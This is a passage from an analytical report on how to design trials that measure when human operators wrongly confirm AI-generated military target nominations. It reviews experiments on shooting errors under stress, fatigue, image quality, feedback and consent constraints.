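*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian experiment in which every decision did have a right answer. The researchers showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon, safe in a shelter 500 metres away, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire.

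In one series of clips, a person holding a rifle or a camera comes out of a cabin and approaches a soldier. In the other, a person carrying a gun or a phone walks past a soldier. The rules of engagement allowed the cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so it was wrong to shoot someone with a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were incorrect.

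The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. What the person was holding mattered much more, at least in the cabin clips. The table below converts the published coefficients into percentages, assuming the researchers used an ordinary logistic model.

| Estimated share of correct decisions | Person armed | Person unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the cabin, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
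| Leaving the cabin, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Walking past, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Walking past, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

On these estimates, cadets shot 71% to 86% of the people who came out of the cabin with a camera but only 6% to 13% of those who walked past with a phone. The cadets and the rules were the same, so the staging of the scene changed the rate of wrongful shooting by a factor of six to twelve. Someone who walks straight towards a soldier with an object in their hands may look more threatening than someone who walks past. Whatever the reason, a trial that used only one of these scenes would have produced a very different estimate of how often cadets shoot the wrong person, depending on which scene it used.

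Dobos and colleagues suggest that the right decision was fairly obvious in their scenes and call for more complex ones. That description fits the phone clips, where the cadets were nearly always right and labels could do little to improve their decisions. But in the camera clips the cadets made many mistakes that a correct label could have prevented, so the lack of a visible benefit there is better evidence that they ignored the labels.

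The researchers offer some possible reasons for this. They had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. People also tend to trust what they can see over information from an unfamiliar source, even when they believe the source is probably accurate. Dobos and colleagues do not claim that such software will have no influence in battle.

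The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect from correct labels. In the higher-resolution cabin clips, the coefficient for a correct label was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. If cadets held fire for 29% of people with cameras on average, a correct label could have changed that to anything from 22% to 38% without reaching statistical significance. The model has no separate term for an unarmed person whom the software labels as armed, which is the case most like a false nomination. The match is only partial, because the label describes an object and does not propose a target as a nomination does.

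The effect of image quality is easier to apply to targeting trials. The estimated rate of wrongful shooting was higher in the lower-resolution clips, rising from 71% to 86% in the camera series and from 6% to 13% in the phone series. A trial that uses clean, sharp images will therefore probably understate false confirmations. This is one of the safer predictions about task realism, because poor images make targets and non-targets harder to tell apart. It would not hold for a unit that responds to poor images by demanding more evidence before confirming a target.

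### What rifle drills measure

Many experiments on wrongful shooting use a rifle and a projected figure instead of a screen and a queue. In one of the larger experiments, *Examining cognition in action* (2025), Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues tested 356 American soldiers from 45 squads. The soldiers stood in front of life-size images and held imitation M4 rifles, which weighed the same as real ones and simulated firing with compressed air. Each image appeared for one second. Twenty-five showed a person pointing a weapon at the soldier and five showed an unarmed person.

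The soldiers came from two army bases and wrongly fired at 29% of the unarmed figures at the first base and 22% at the second. These rates are not sound estimates of a false confirmation rate. The soldiers had one second to respond, so many errors probably happened because a soldier had begun to pull the trigger and couldn't stop in time. An operator confirming a target usually has longer, isn't in the target's line of fire, and sees it through sensors that may be far away. The rifle drill also has no machine proposing the target, so it can't measure whether people follow bad advice.

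Rifle drills become more relevant as the operator's job gets faster. An operator who clicks "accept" every few seconds may come to do it automatically, and must then interrupt a habit to catch a false nomination. The ability to stop a response in time should hardly matter when the operator has ten minutes to compare sources.

Zanesco and colleagues tested whether a cheap laboratory test could predict performance in the drill. In their attention test, digits appear one at a time and the soldier presses a key for every digit except 3. Soldiers who did better on this test also tended to fire at fewer unarmed figures. The correlation was 0.22 at the first base and 0.17 at the second, for a pooled estimate of 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.30), which explains about 3% of the variation between soldiers.

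A second laboratory test, of memory for faces, was a worse predictor. Its correlation with a shooting drill that required soldiers to remember their targets was 0.39 at the first base and 0.04 at the second. If the researchers had stopped after the first base, they would not have known that this promising result didn't replicate.

The low correlation for attention doesn't necessarily mean that attention is unimportant, because five unarmed figures are too few to measure a soldier's tendency to shoot. If every soldier had the same chance of holding fire, luck would give scores a standard deviation of about 20.3 percentage points at the first base and 18.6 at the second. The observed standard deviations were 20.5 and 18.7. The drill barely distinguished one soldier from another, so no laboratory test could have predicted its scores well. With 30 unarmed figures instead of 5, the standard deviation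 due to luck would fall to about 8 points.

The same arithmetic applies to a trial of confirming operators. If twenty false nominations are spread over ten people, each person gets two, which may be enough for a rough group average but is too few to identify which operators need more training. Even a perfect correlation would only link the laboratory test to another simulation. Zanesco and colleagues cite earlier work that linked marksmanship in simulators to marksmanship with live ammunition, but hitting a target is a different skill from choosing the right one.

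### How to validate a task

In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance*, a Dutch team (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026) set out to check whether a realistic task measured what they intended. They tested 15 special forces operators and 17 soldiers who support special forces. Each participant wore a headset and cleared eight virtual rooms alone, then did so again the next morning after a night without sleep. For the second attempt, the researchers mirrored the rooms and changed their appearance so that participants couldn't rely on memory.

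Experts scored 15 actions, such as checking a blind spot before walking past it. The researchers also counted shots at unarmed people and measured the time between an enemy's weapon coming into view and the participant's first shot. These measures then went through several checks:

| Check | Actions showing awareness of threats | Time to first shot |
|---|---|---|
| Do two raters agree? | Substantially (kappa 0.74) | Very closely (correlation 0.93) |
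| Does a person score similarly on both days? | To some extent (r = 0.43, p = 0.015) | Not clearly (r = 0.26, p = 0.15) |
| Do special forces do better? | Yes, 72% against 57% | No significant difference |

Agreement between raters isn't enough to show that a measure is reliable, as the response times illustrate. Two people watching the same video measured almost identical times, but a participant's time on one day poorly predicted their time on the next. Koedijk and colleagues suggest that some participants aimed more carefully before firing and that enemies sometimes appeared at the edge of the participant's vision. The raters measured the times accurately, but those times depended heavily on how each scene unfolded.

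The special forces operators also fired at fewer unarmed people, averaging 0.27 errors out of a possible four, against 0.88 for the support soldiers (p = 0.02). This result is encouraging, because a task on which experts do no better than other soldiers probably misses something about the job. The evidence is limited, however, because the special forces were on average four years older and had almost four more years of military experience. The result also does not show whether someone who does well in the virtual rooms will do well in a real one.

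None of the measures worsened significantly after the sleepless night. Practice on the first day may have made up for the loss of sleep. A trial that always runs its easy condition first can hide a real effect in this way, and the Dutch researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary the order.

A trial of operators who confirm nominations could use the same checks. Two experts would independently decide whether each nomination was false, operators would repeat the task on another day with an equivalent set, and trained imagery analysts would have to outperform soldiers from other jobs. A task that failed these checks would be a poor basis for a safety case, however realistic it looked.

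### Scripts and adaptive enemies

Participants in the Dutch test may also have learned a script. The support soldiers tended to shoot faster on the second day, though the change was not statistically significant. Koedijk and colleagues think participants may have noticed that people in the rooms often carried firearms. They recommend giving some of those people phones or other harmless objects, so that participants have to look more carefully.

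Participants who learn the script can bias a targeting trial in either direction. If almost every nomination is true, they may stop checking. If they work out that the organisers plant one false nomination in every batch of ten, they will look for it and relax once they find it. This would make the catch rate look high, even though the same participants might miss a second false nomination in the batch.

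A bigger problem is that a script contains only the deceptions its writers thought of. A real enemy can watch which objects get attacked and build decoys to match. The operator in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.9, accepts 95% of true nominations and 10% of false ones. Suppose the enemy builds decoys that halve d′, while real launchers still look the same and the operator still demands the same evidence. The operator will still accept 95% of true nominations but also 57% of false ones.

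Scripted trials will probably understate false confirmations against an enemy who uses decoys well. The size of the error depends on the enemy's skill, which the scriptwriters can only guess. Against an enemy who doesn't use decoys, a script full of traps could overstate the problem. Free-play exercises, in which the opposing side chooses its own actions, are one way to reduce the guesswork.

### Streams of decisions and feedback

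A survey usually presents a few separate cases, while an operator confirming a machine's nominations works through a stream of them and learns how often the machine is wrong. A sensible operator will use that knowledge. If nine nominations in ten are correct, a blurred image that could be either a launcher or a lorry is more likely to be a launcher.

Signal detection theory gives the size of this effect for an ideal operator. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the criterion that produces the most correct answers is

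c = (1/d′) × ln(share of nominations that are false / share that are true).

With a d′ of 2 and half of the nominations false, c is 0 and the operator accepts 16% of the false nominations. If only a tenth are false, c is −1.1 and the operator accepts 54% of them. Skill is the same in both cases, and overall accuracy is higher in the second, at 93% against 84%.

This matters for trials that include many false nominations to get enough data. About half of the recommendations in the West Point experiment were wrong, for example. If the machine is wrong much less often in service, such a trial will probably understate the false confirmation rate. Real operators won't follow the formula exactly, and they may regard hitting civilians as worse than missing a launcher. If they consider it nine times worse, the best criterion returns to 0 even when only a tenth of the nominations are false. The prediction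 is fairly safe for operators who mainly want to be right, but less so for those who mainly want to avoid killing civilians.

A trial can reveal the right answer after every decision, so participants soon learn which objects the machine misidentifies. In war, the answer may come days later or not at all, and operators may learn more about the targets they accepted than about those they rejected. A trial with immediate feedback will probably produce fewer false confirmations than a system in service, but this is less certain than the effect of clean images. Feedback can also build too much trust. If a tenth of nominations are false, about 35% of operators will see no false ones among their first ten, and they may conclude that the machine doesn't make mistakes.

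One precaution is to withhold feedback during the scored part of a trial, unless operators will have it in service. Another is to run enough practice nominations for every operator to see several of the machine's errors. These choices should also match what the armed force plans to do, because a unit that teaches its analysts about known errors is using a different safeguard from one that only gives them access to the system.

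### Consequences and being watched

Nobody in these experiments could kill anyone. It isn't clear whether this makes false confirmations more or less common, because fear of hitting civilians discourages confirming a target, while fear of missing a launcher encourages it. Without either fear, participants may adopt whatever attitude the instructions suggest. The cadets who fired so often at people with cameras had just read that their job was to protect colleagues, and shooting the wrong person had no consequences for them.

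Descriptions of consequences influence people to some extent. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* became more reluctant to act on the AI's intelligence when expected collateral damage was high, even though the civilians were hypothetical. This suggests that a trial can get the direction of such an effect right by describing the harm, but it doesn't show how much larger or smaller the effect would be if the civilians were real.

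Some attitudes that affect approval may also be hard to reproduce in a trial. According to the reader's comment under *AI for Military Support*, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. Researchers can measure how vengeful someone feels on the day of a survey, but that feeling may change after an attack on the person's own unit.

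The trial task also lacks real responsibility. Dobos and colleagues describe moral buffering, in which people protect themselves from guilt by assigning part of the blame for a decision to a machine. An operator who expects to feel guilty about a mistaken strike might accept a nomination more readily because the machine proposed it. In a trial with no victims there is little guilt to avoid, so the effect could be absent. If moral buffering is common in combat, trials will understate false confirmations, but none of these experiments tested for it.

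High motivation doesn't solve this problem. The soldiers in the American rifle study rated their motivation at 6.4 out of 7. In a pilot version of the Dutch test, special forces reported stress of 35 out of 100, about the same as in physical training with actors and paint ammunition. Both results suggest that a simulation can engage soldiers as much as ordinary training does, but ordinary training doesn't require them to make real decisions about whether someone dies.

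People take extra care when they are observed, which probably lowers false confirmations, though by an unknown amount. Another reader of *AI for Military Support* wondered whether the Israeli personnel reacted differently because they were under scrutiny. The concern is reasonable, since the role of AI in Gaza was already controversial and few soldiers would want researchers to see them approving strikes carelessly.

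Instructions can make the effect stronger. Telling participants just before they start that a system makes mistakes encourages them to look for mistakes. Real operators may receive the same warning, but months before the shift in which it matters. A trial could measure the warning's influence by randomly giving half of its operators an explicit warning and the other half only the briefing a unit would normally receive. If the warned group catches many more false nominations, the other group's lower catch rate would be the better estimate for an ordinary shift.

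## Stress, fear and fatigue as test conditions

People in a trial are usually safe, fed and rested, and they know that nobody will die. Researchers have tried to take away some of that comfort with electric shocks, plastic pellets, mock prison camps and, in the 1950s, faked emergencies. Many of these experiments counted how often people shot the wrong figure, an error that resembles a false confirmation except that no machine proposed the target.

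### Criterion and sensitivity under stress

Fear can narrow attention to whatever looks most dangerous, so that a person misses the rest of the scene. It can also make people answer faster, which leaves less time to gather evidence. Either change could reduce sensitivity. Fear may also shift the criterion, because treating every figure as a threat is sensible when missing a real one could be fatal. Lost sleep probably mainly reduces sensitivity, since tired people react slowly and have trouble paying attention, but it could also shift the criterion if they stop checking.

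The table below starts with the operator from the first section, who accepts 95% of true nominations and 10% of false ones. It then shows two ways the false confirmation rate could double.

| | True nominations accepted | False nominations accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and rested | 95% | 10% | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Criterion shifts | 98% | 20% | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Sensitivity falls | 89% | 20% | 2.0 | −0.2 |

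An operator whose criterion has shifted can still read the images. Firm instructions to demand more evidence could restore the original acceptance rates of 95% for true nominations and 10% for false ones. The same instructions would work poorly for an operator who has lost sensitivity. With a d′ of 2.0, an operator who accepted only 10% of false nominations would accept only 78% of true ones. That operator needs sleep, more time or better images. A stress trial therefore has to report how people handled true nominations as well as false ones.

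### Threat of electric shock

In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) tested 79 American soldiers, all men, with an average age of 23. Most had never deployed. Each soldier stood among five screens with a rifle while an animated figure in camouflage walked towards him. The soldier had to shoot enemies and let friendly figures pass, going only by the camouflage pattern. To create doubt, the researchers blended the two patterns, so an enemy's uniform could be as little as 51% enemy pattern.

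Every soldier did the task twice, 24 hours apart. It took about half an hour and combined memory, navigation and shooting, including 15 shooting decisions. In one session a belt around the soldier's torso gave him an electric shock after each mistake, and in the other it only vibrated. The researchers balanced the order of the two sessions across soldiers.

| | Vibration | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
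| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Distance of the enemy when correctly shot | 38.6 | 40.5 |
| Enemies shot, clear uniforms | 64% | 82% |
| Enemies shot, blended uniforms | 81% | 77% |
| Friendly figures shot, clear uniforms | 11% | 12% |
| Friendly figures shot, blended uniforms | 29% | 27% |

Sensitivity was higher under threat of shock, but not significantly so (p = 0.064), and the criterion did not differ significantly either. Soldiers were less confident under threat of shock (p < 0.001) and fired when the enemy was about 5% farther away (p = 0.027). When they risked only the vibration, they took longer over blended uniforms, which were harder to identify, than over clear ones, but under threat of shock they fired equally early at both.

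Image quality mattered far more than the threat. Blended uniforms more than doubled the rate at which soldiers shot friendly figures, and moved the soldiers' decision criterion towards shooting in both sessions.

These soldiers were hardly afraid, so their results do not show that fear leaves identification intact. On a scale from 20 to 80, their anxiety averaged 33 after the shock session and 32 after the vibration session, both in the range for little or no anxiety. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ between the sessions. Heart rate during the shooting task was higher under threat, at 90 beats per minute against 83, but it had also been about 3 beats higher at rest. The safety protocol may explain some of the lack of fear, since the researchers set the belt one level below the strongest shock each soldier had been willing to give himself.

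Cantelon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for stress was mixed and suggest several reasons. A shock that follows a mistake is fairly predictable, and predictable threats are less upsetting. The sessions took place in the morning, when cortisol is falling anyway, and soldiers answered the anxiety questionnaire about five minutes after the task ended.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. If a soldier's scores in the two sessions were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of friendly figures in blended uniforms that were shot would run from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because the same men were tested twice.

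The belt also shocked soldiers for both kinds of mistake, shooting a friend and letting an enemy pass, so a soldier who wanted to avoid shocks had no particular reason to shift his criterion. The penalties for these two mistakes are rarely so even in combat.

### Rifle simulators, pellets and return fire

A similar comparison did produce an effect in an Army rifle simulator. *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* (Spangler, Gamble and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 25 infantrymen and members of military police tactical teams, with an average age of 31. Two figures appeared together for two seconds on screens that almost surrounded the soldier. Each condition had 128 pairs. In half of them one figure held a pistol, and in the rest both were harmless.

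Soldiers held fire on 88% of the harmless pairs when a mistake triggered a vibration, but on 84% when it triggered a shock (p = 0.002). Shots at harmless pairs therefore rose by a third, from 12% to 16%.

*Linking Emotional Reactivity Between Laboratory Tasks and Immersive Environments* (Roy, Wasylyshyn and colleagues, 2019) reports that overall accuracy in the same simulator fell from 87% to 84% under threat of shock. The soldiers were almost certainly the same, so this is not a second, independent result, but it helps separate sensitivity from criterion. If overall accuracy was 87% and soldiers spared 88% of harmless pairs, they must have shot about 86% of armed figures. The same calculation gives 84% under threat of shock. On those estimates, d′ fell from about 2.3 to 2.0 while the criterion hardly changed. The published averages are rounded, so these estimates are approximate, but the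 soldiers seem to have become slightly worse at telling the figures apart rather than readier to shoot.

The soldiers were not very calm in the vibration condition. They averaged 58 on an anxiety checklist after it and 61 after the shock condition, compared with 48 after looking at distressing military photographs in a laboratory on another day. Being in the simulator seems to have raised anxiety more than the shocks did, so the 4-point rise in wrong shots may understate the difference between a calm soldier and a frightened one.

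Police researchers have used more painful threats. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that tracked the eyes of police officers, trainees or students during use-of-force tasks. Three Dutch experiments used a cannon that fired plastic pellets at officers' legs, and anxiety rose from 3.1 to 7.1 on the researchers' scale. In one of them, with 36 officers, wrongful shootings of unarmed suspects rose by about 55%, from 11.8% to 18.3%, though Li and Cui describe this as nearly a doubling.

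Where officers looked, and for how long, did not differ significantly between the high- and low-anxiety conditions. They shot unarmed suspects after about 380 milliseconds and armed ones after about 461, so many of the wrongful shots came before the officer could have confirmed what the suspect was holding. The researchers concluded that officers under threat expected a gun and fired on that expectation. This would be a shift in criterion, but a loss of sensitivity can't be ruled out without knowing how often officers failed to shoot armed suspects.

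In a follow-up experiment, the rate of wrongful shootings was 9.7% under low threat and 16.5% under high threat, and three weeks of practical training did not narrow the gap.

Evidence that threat made officers see less is limited. In the earliest of the Dutch experiments, which had only seven participants, officers blinked three times as often under threat and had their eyes closed for 2.6% of the time instead of 0.65%.

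Another Dutch experiment, which Li and Cui describe as using return fire, found that accuracy fell from 85.16% to 80.10% under pressure. Accuracy here means whether shots hit, not whether officers chose the right person. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because the review's numbers for this experiment are hard to reconcile. Ordinary officers scored 54% under pressure and arrest-unit officers 81%, so for the overall average to be 80%, a third group of officers awaiting selection would have had to hit about 99% of the time.

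The same stressor raised anxiety from 3.1 to 4.7 among ordinary officers but only from 1.9 to 2.0 among the specialist arrest unit, whose accuracy stayed at about 81%. The earlier comparisons of students and soldiers suggest recruiting experienced operators, but a trial that does so may need a stronger stressor to show how stress affects performance.

Across these experiments, errors rose most where people were most frightened. The rate of wrong shots barely changed in the 2024 shock study, but it rose by 4 percentage points in the rifle simulator and by 6 or 7 under pellet fire. The tasks differed too much to establish a dose-response curve, but the pattern is a good reason not to treat the 2024 result as reassuring.

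### Captivity and days without sleep

Armed forces put their own people under much greater stress in training than researchers can in a laboratory. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) used such training at a US military survival school for their study, *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*. According to Police1, about 500 trainees went without food and sleep for 48 hours in a mock prisoner-of-war camp before two interrogations of about 40 minutes each, four hours apart. In the low-stress interrogation, the interrogator tried to trick the trainee into giving up information, while the high-stress one included real physical confrontation.

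Nearly seven in ten participants misidentified someone after high-stress questioning, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025). Those who were absolutely certain were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

All the trainees were hungry and exhausted during both interrogations, so the difference in results between the two isolates the effect of the confrontation. The seven-in-ten figure is an absolute rate that reflects the combined effects of hunger, lost sleep, fear and the general difficulty of remembering a stranger's face.

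A confirming operator also does a different task, usually with the image on the screen rather than from memory, so the misidentification rate is weak evidence of how often operators would accept false nominations. The finding about confidence is more useful, because stress could make it unsafe to let operators skip a second check whenever they feel sure. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy in the 2024 shock study, where soldiers became less confident but no less accurate.

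People may also differ in how well they cope with stress. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2007) gave 53 Army personnel a neutral test of memory for faces 48 hours after a stressful interrogation. Those who scored higher were also better at picking out their interrogator. A simple test of skill might therefore help predict performance after stress, although the attention and face tests in the rifle study by Zanesco and colleagues predicted very little.

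Eyewitness research has not always found that stress is harmful. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) pooled 27 tests of stress and identification. It also describes an earlier review of 21 studies, of which 11 found that arousal reduced accuracy and 10 found a gain or no loss. The proposed explanation was an inverted U, in which moderate arousal improves performance and extreme arousal impairs it. This is plausible, but it can account for almost any result unless researchers measure how aroused people were. In a targeting trial, a mild stressor might improve performance and make operators look safer than they would be in combat.

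Field studies of sleep loss have mostly used general mental tests. Lieberman, Bathalon and colleagues (2005), in *Severe decrements in cognition function and mood induced by sleep loss*, followed 31 officers from an elite US Army unit through 53 hours of simulated combat in the heat. The officers slept for about three hours in total and lost 4 kg, most of it water. Their vigilance, reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning all deteriorated (p < 0.001).

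These results don't show how much of the decline came from lost sleep and how much from heat, thirst or hunger. That may not matter for predicting performance in a similar operation, where soldiers would face all of them together, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because an air-conditioned headquarters with plenty of water would remove the heat and thirst but not the lack of sleep. The officers also did not have to separate targets from non-targets in the tests. Poor attention and memory would probably lower an operator's sensitivity, but the results don't show how the criterion would change.

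According to a US military document on GulfLINK (1996), the Defense Department's Gulf War archive, commanders and other command-and-control staff are particularly likely to miss sleep in continuous operations. The document adds that lost sleep impairs decision-making sooner than physical performance. A commander who judges a team by whether people are still on their feet could therefore keep them at their screens too long.

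The effects of a single night without sleep may not show up in a trial, and they did not in the Dutch virtual-reality test. A long watch is a separate problem because attention declines slowly over hours of monitoring, even in people who have slept well.

### Mental fatigue on a live-fire range

*Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017) tested a shorter kind of fatigue with live ammunition. Twenty infantry soldiers came to a shooting range on two days, having been told to sleep at least seven hours beforehand. On one day, chosen at random, they spent 49 minutes on a tedious computer task, pressing a button for every digit except 3. On the other, they watched a documentary about trains for the same length of time.

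They then fired at silhouettes that popped up for 0.6 seconds at 25, 50 or 100 metres. White lines on each silhouette showed whether to shoot. Four in five were targets.

| | After the documentary | After the tiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots (errors of commission) | 32% | 48% |
| Targets not shot at | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Shots that hit | 78% | 76% |
| Distance of shots from the centre | 38.6 cm | 37.7 cm |
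| Response time | 795 ms | 792 ms |

Fatigue made the soldiers' decisions much worse but did not change their aim. Wrong shots rose by half (p = 0.001), while no other difference in the table came close to significance. Scoring only hits would have made the tiring task look harmless.

Calculated from the first two rows, d′ falls from about 2.0 to 1.5, and the criterion moves slightly further towards shooting, from −0.5 to −0.7. After the tiring task, soldiers who fired faster tended to make more wrong shots (r = −0.62), which suggests that many recognised the signal to hold fire but could not stop in time. The drop in d′ therefore may not mean that tired soldiers saw the white lines less clearly.

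The computer task and the shooting task both required people to stop a habitual response, so the experiment wore out the same ability that it then tested. Head and colleagues give this overlap as a likely reason for the large effect, and it limits how far the result applies to operators who confirm targets. They also counted shots fired in the gaps between silhouettes as errors of commission, so the 48% figure includes more than shots at harmless silhouettes. Like the rifle drills, the experiment is most relevant to operators who click through nominations every few seconds.

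### The Army's faked emergencies

All of these participants except the survival-school trainees knew that the worst outcome was a small shock, a sting or a bad score. In the 1950s the Human Resources Research Office, which George Washington University ran under contract to the US Army, conducted experiments in which participants had no such assurance. Its researchers had studied 300 infantrymen in Korea, whom post-battle interviews had identified as either very effective or very ineffective. They wanted to see whether the traits that distinguished the two groups would predict performance in other soldiers, but the war was over, so they needed a substitute for combat.

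*Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes a failed attempt to induce stress with realistic substitutes. The team first marched soldiers 12 miles, allowed them little sleep and sent them through a mock village, a jump tower and a foxhole with small TNT charges exploding about ten yards away. Neither tests nor the soldiers' own reports showed any sign of stress.

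They next built a course with rope bridges about 60 feet above the ground, explosions, live rounds overhead and a bridge that dropped a foot while a soldier was crossing it. Every visiting observer thought it looked convincing, but most of the soldiers said it was exciting and enjoyable.

Finally, the team harassed one group for three days and nights, giving them little sleep and cold rations, while another group read and played cards in comfortable quarters. The two groups' test scores did not differ, and the comfortable group tended to be more upset.

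The researchers concluded that soldiers did not believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat. Making an exercise look more like battle would not change that. To frighten people, the researchers had to convince them that something had gone wrong and that nobody was protecting or testing them. They ran five such situations with 20 to 30 soldiers each:

- Passengers on a military aircraft heard that engine and landing-gear trouble would force a crash landing, and had to fill in emergency forms.
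- A soldier alone at a radio post heard that a forest fire was approaching.
- A soldier at a similar post heard that artillery shells were landing outside their intended area, and then explosions began nearby.
- A soldier carrying a radiation meter, which the researchers controlled, watched it show a dangerous dose.
- A soldier on a work detail caused an explosion, apparently by failing to follow instructions, and heard that it had injured someone.

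The artillery situation took a lot of work to stage. A driver left the soldier about 300 yards up a canyon to identify passing aircraft, and a real helicopter flew over so that he had something to report. After about 25 minutes he overheard taped radio messages about stray shells. A demolitions expert hidden on the canyon rim then set off the first of six buried charges. When the soldier tried to call for help, his transmitter appeared to be broken. The researchers listened through a hidden wire and scored how well he repaired it.

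The team also tried telling soldiers that a medic had accidentally injected air into their blood. They stopped after six soldiers because the soldiers either disproved the claim or did not understand the consequences of such an injection.

None of the men had volunteered, because Berkun and colleagues thought that volunteers would spoil the surprise and would not represent soldiers in general. As precautions, they chose only men in the Army's two highest categories of mental and physical fitness, watched or listened to them throughout, and kept medical staff nearby. A clinical psychologist explained the deception immediately afterwards, and the team interviewed each man again one or two weeks later.

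*Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) reports experiments on the fear of death or injury. *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) discusses the crash-landing, artillery and injury scenarios from those experiments again. The soldiers filled in forms and repaired radios and telephones, so even these experiments can't show how often a person in fear of death mistakes a harmless object for a target.

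### What consent rules out

An ethics board today would be very unlikely to approve these experiments. Spangler and colleagues worked under 32 CFR 219, the US Defense Department's version of the federal rules on research with people. Under those rules, a board can waive informed consent only if the research involves minimal risk, roughly no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life. Making participants believe that artillery is about to kill them exceeds minimal risk, so a board could not waive their consent.

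The rules still permit a fair amount of discomfort if participants agree to it. The soldiers in the shock experiments consented in writing, and Spangler and colleagues excluded anyone with a heart condition or a mood or anxiety disorder. The simulator left at least a minute between shocks, and soldiers in the live-fire experiment could withdraw at any time without penalty. The rules also permit some deception, but not deception that terrifies people without their agreement.

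Rank makes it harder to know whether soldiers have freely agreed to take part. A private whose commander asks for volunteers may worry that refusing will hurt his career, and a sergeant may be unwilling to quit halfway in front of his squad. Defense Department rules forbid superiors to influence the decision, but a subordinate can still guess what a superior wants. The West Point cadets faced a milder version of this problem because the director of their course invited them.

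Proper consent can also bias the sample, because people who fear shocks can decline to take part. The volunteers may then be calmer than the average soldier, and excluding people with anxiety disorders makes this more likely. Stress trials could therefore understate how much fear affects a whole unit.

Consent limits realism mainly because participants learn that they are in an experiment. The 1950s team found that soldiers who knew they were safe were not afraid, however loud the explosions, and researchers running a modern trial have to let participants know that they are safe. Better graphics won't solve this. Researchers can make the stress somewhat more realistic by adding an identification task to training that the armed forces would run anyway, as Morgan and colleagues did with memory for faces, but they then have to accept whatever stress the instructors choose to apply.

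### Stress far from the front

Most of these experiments tried to imitate an infantry soldier's fear of being shot. Operators who confirm targets often work in headquarters far from the target, where they may be in little danger. Being shot at with pellets encourages people to fire first, whereas fear of killing civilians would discourage an operator from confirming a target. The rise in wrongful shootings among police officers therefore can't be added to an operator's false confirmation rate, which may not rise under stress at all.

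The situation in which a soldier believed he had injured someone is probably closest to the operator's position. The soldier was in no danger, and his distress came from believing he had caused harm. None of the later experiments on wrong shots reproduced that kind of stress.

In many headquarters, lost sleep and pressure from the number of nominations are likely to matter more than fear. This partly helps trial designers, because volunteers can consent to staying awake and no deception is necessary. But even distant headquarters are targets, and a team confirming nominations during a missile attack faces some of the same fear as an infantry unit.

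### What a stress trial has to show

A trial needs a manipulation check, a measurement showing that the stressful condition did cause stress. The check has to be separate from the result. Spangler and colleagues used the drop in correct decisions as their check, which makes the argument circular, because a condition that frightened everyone but left their decisions intact would count as not stressful. Berkun and colleagues used a better standard in 1959. They looked for stress in observers' judgments, the soldiers' own reports, and changes in behaviour and in the body, and called a situation stressful only if it met a specified combination of the four.

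Bodily measures are not enough on their own, because heart rate also rises with exercise or excitement. The measurements agreed better in the live-fire experiment. Soldiers rated the workload of the tiring task at 60, compared with 31 for the documentary, and their heart rate varied less from beat to beat during the tiring task, as it tends to under strain.

A trial report should also state how much stress or fatigue the participants experienced. Sleep-loss trials should report hours awake and hours slept over the previous several days, and trials that use a threat should report the strength and frequency of the shocks or pellets and how anxious each group became. *Psychological Aspects of Military Performance in Hot Environments*, a chapter on military medicine, lists experience, mood, motivation and the length of the task among the factors that change how people respond, so two units that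 go through the same procedure may experience very different levels of stress or fatigue.

A trial's duration limits the claims it can support. Each condition in the rifle simulator lasted about 17 minutes, and the simulated combat lasted 53 hours. A result from either could help predict how an operator performs on a first bad night, but not in the third week of a war, when people may have adapted or may be close to collapse. *Cognitive function and mood during acute cold stress after extended military training* (2009) used a longer exposure, testing 15 men in cold air immediately after the Army's 61-day Ranger course, again two days later and on a third occasion. This design can measure recovery, but every man was tested exhausted first and rested later, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

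The safest comparison tests the same people in calm and stressful conditions, in random order, with equivalent nominations in each. In the rifle simulator, the 4-point rise in wrong shots was highly significant because each soldier was compared with himself. If the same averages had come from two separate groups of 25, chance alone would have produced a gap that large about one time in eight. Separate groups would have needed more than 100 soldiers each to measure the effect as precisely.

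## Workload, unit tempo and rules of engagement

A calm and rested operator can still make more mistakes when nominations arrive faster than anyone can check them. Tempo is how fast a unit must handle nominations and for how many hours or days. Trials usually control it with a time limit for each case. In a real unit, tempo depends on how many nominations the machine produces, how many people check them and what their orders require them to check.

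### Time per decision

The average time available for each nomination is

t = 60n / r

where t is in minutes, n is the number of operators and r is the number of nominations per hour. Four operators facing 80 nominations an hour have 3 minutes for each. At 480 an hour they have 30 seconds.

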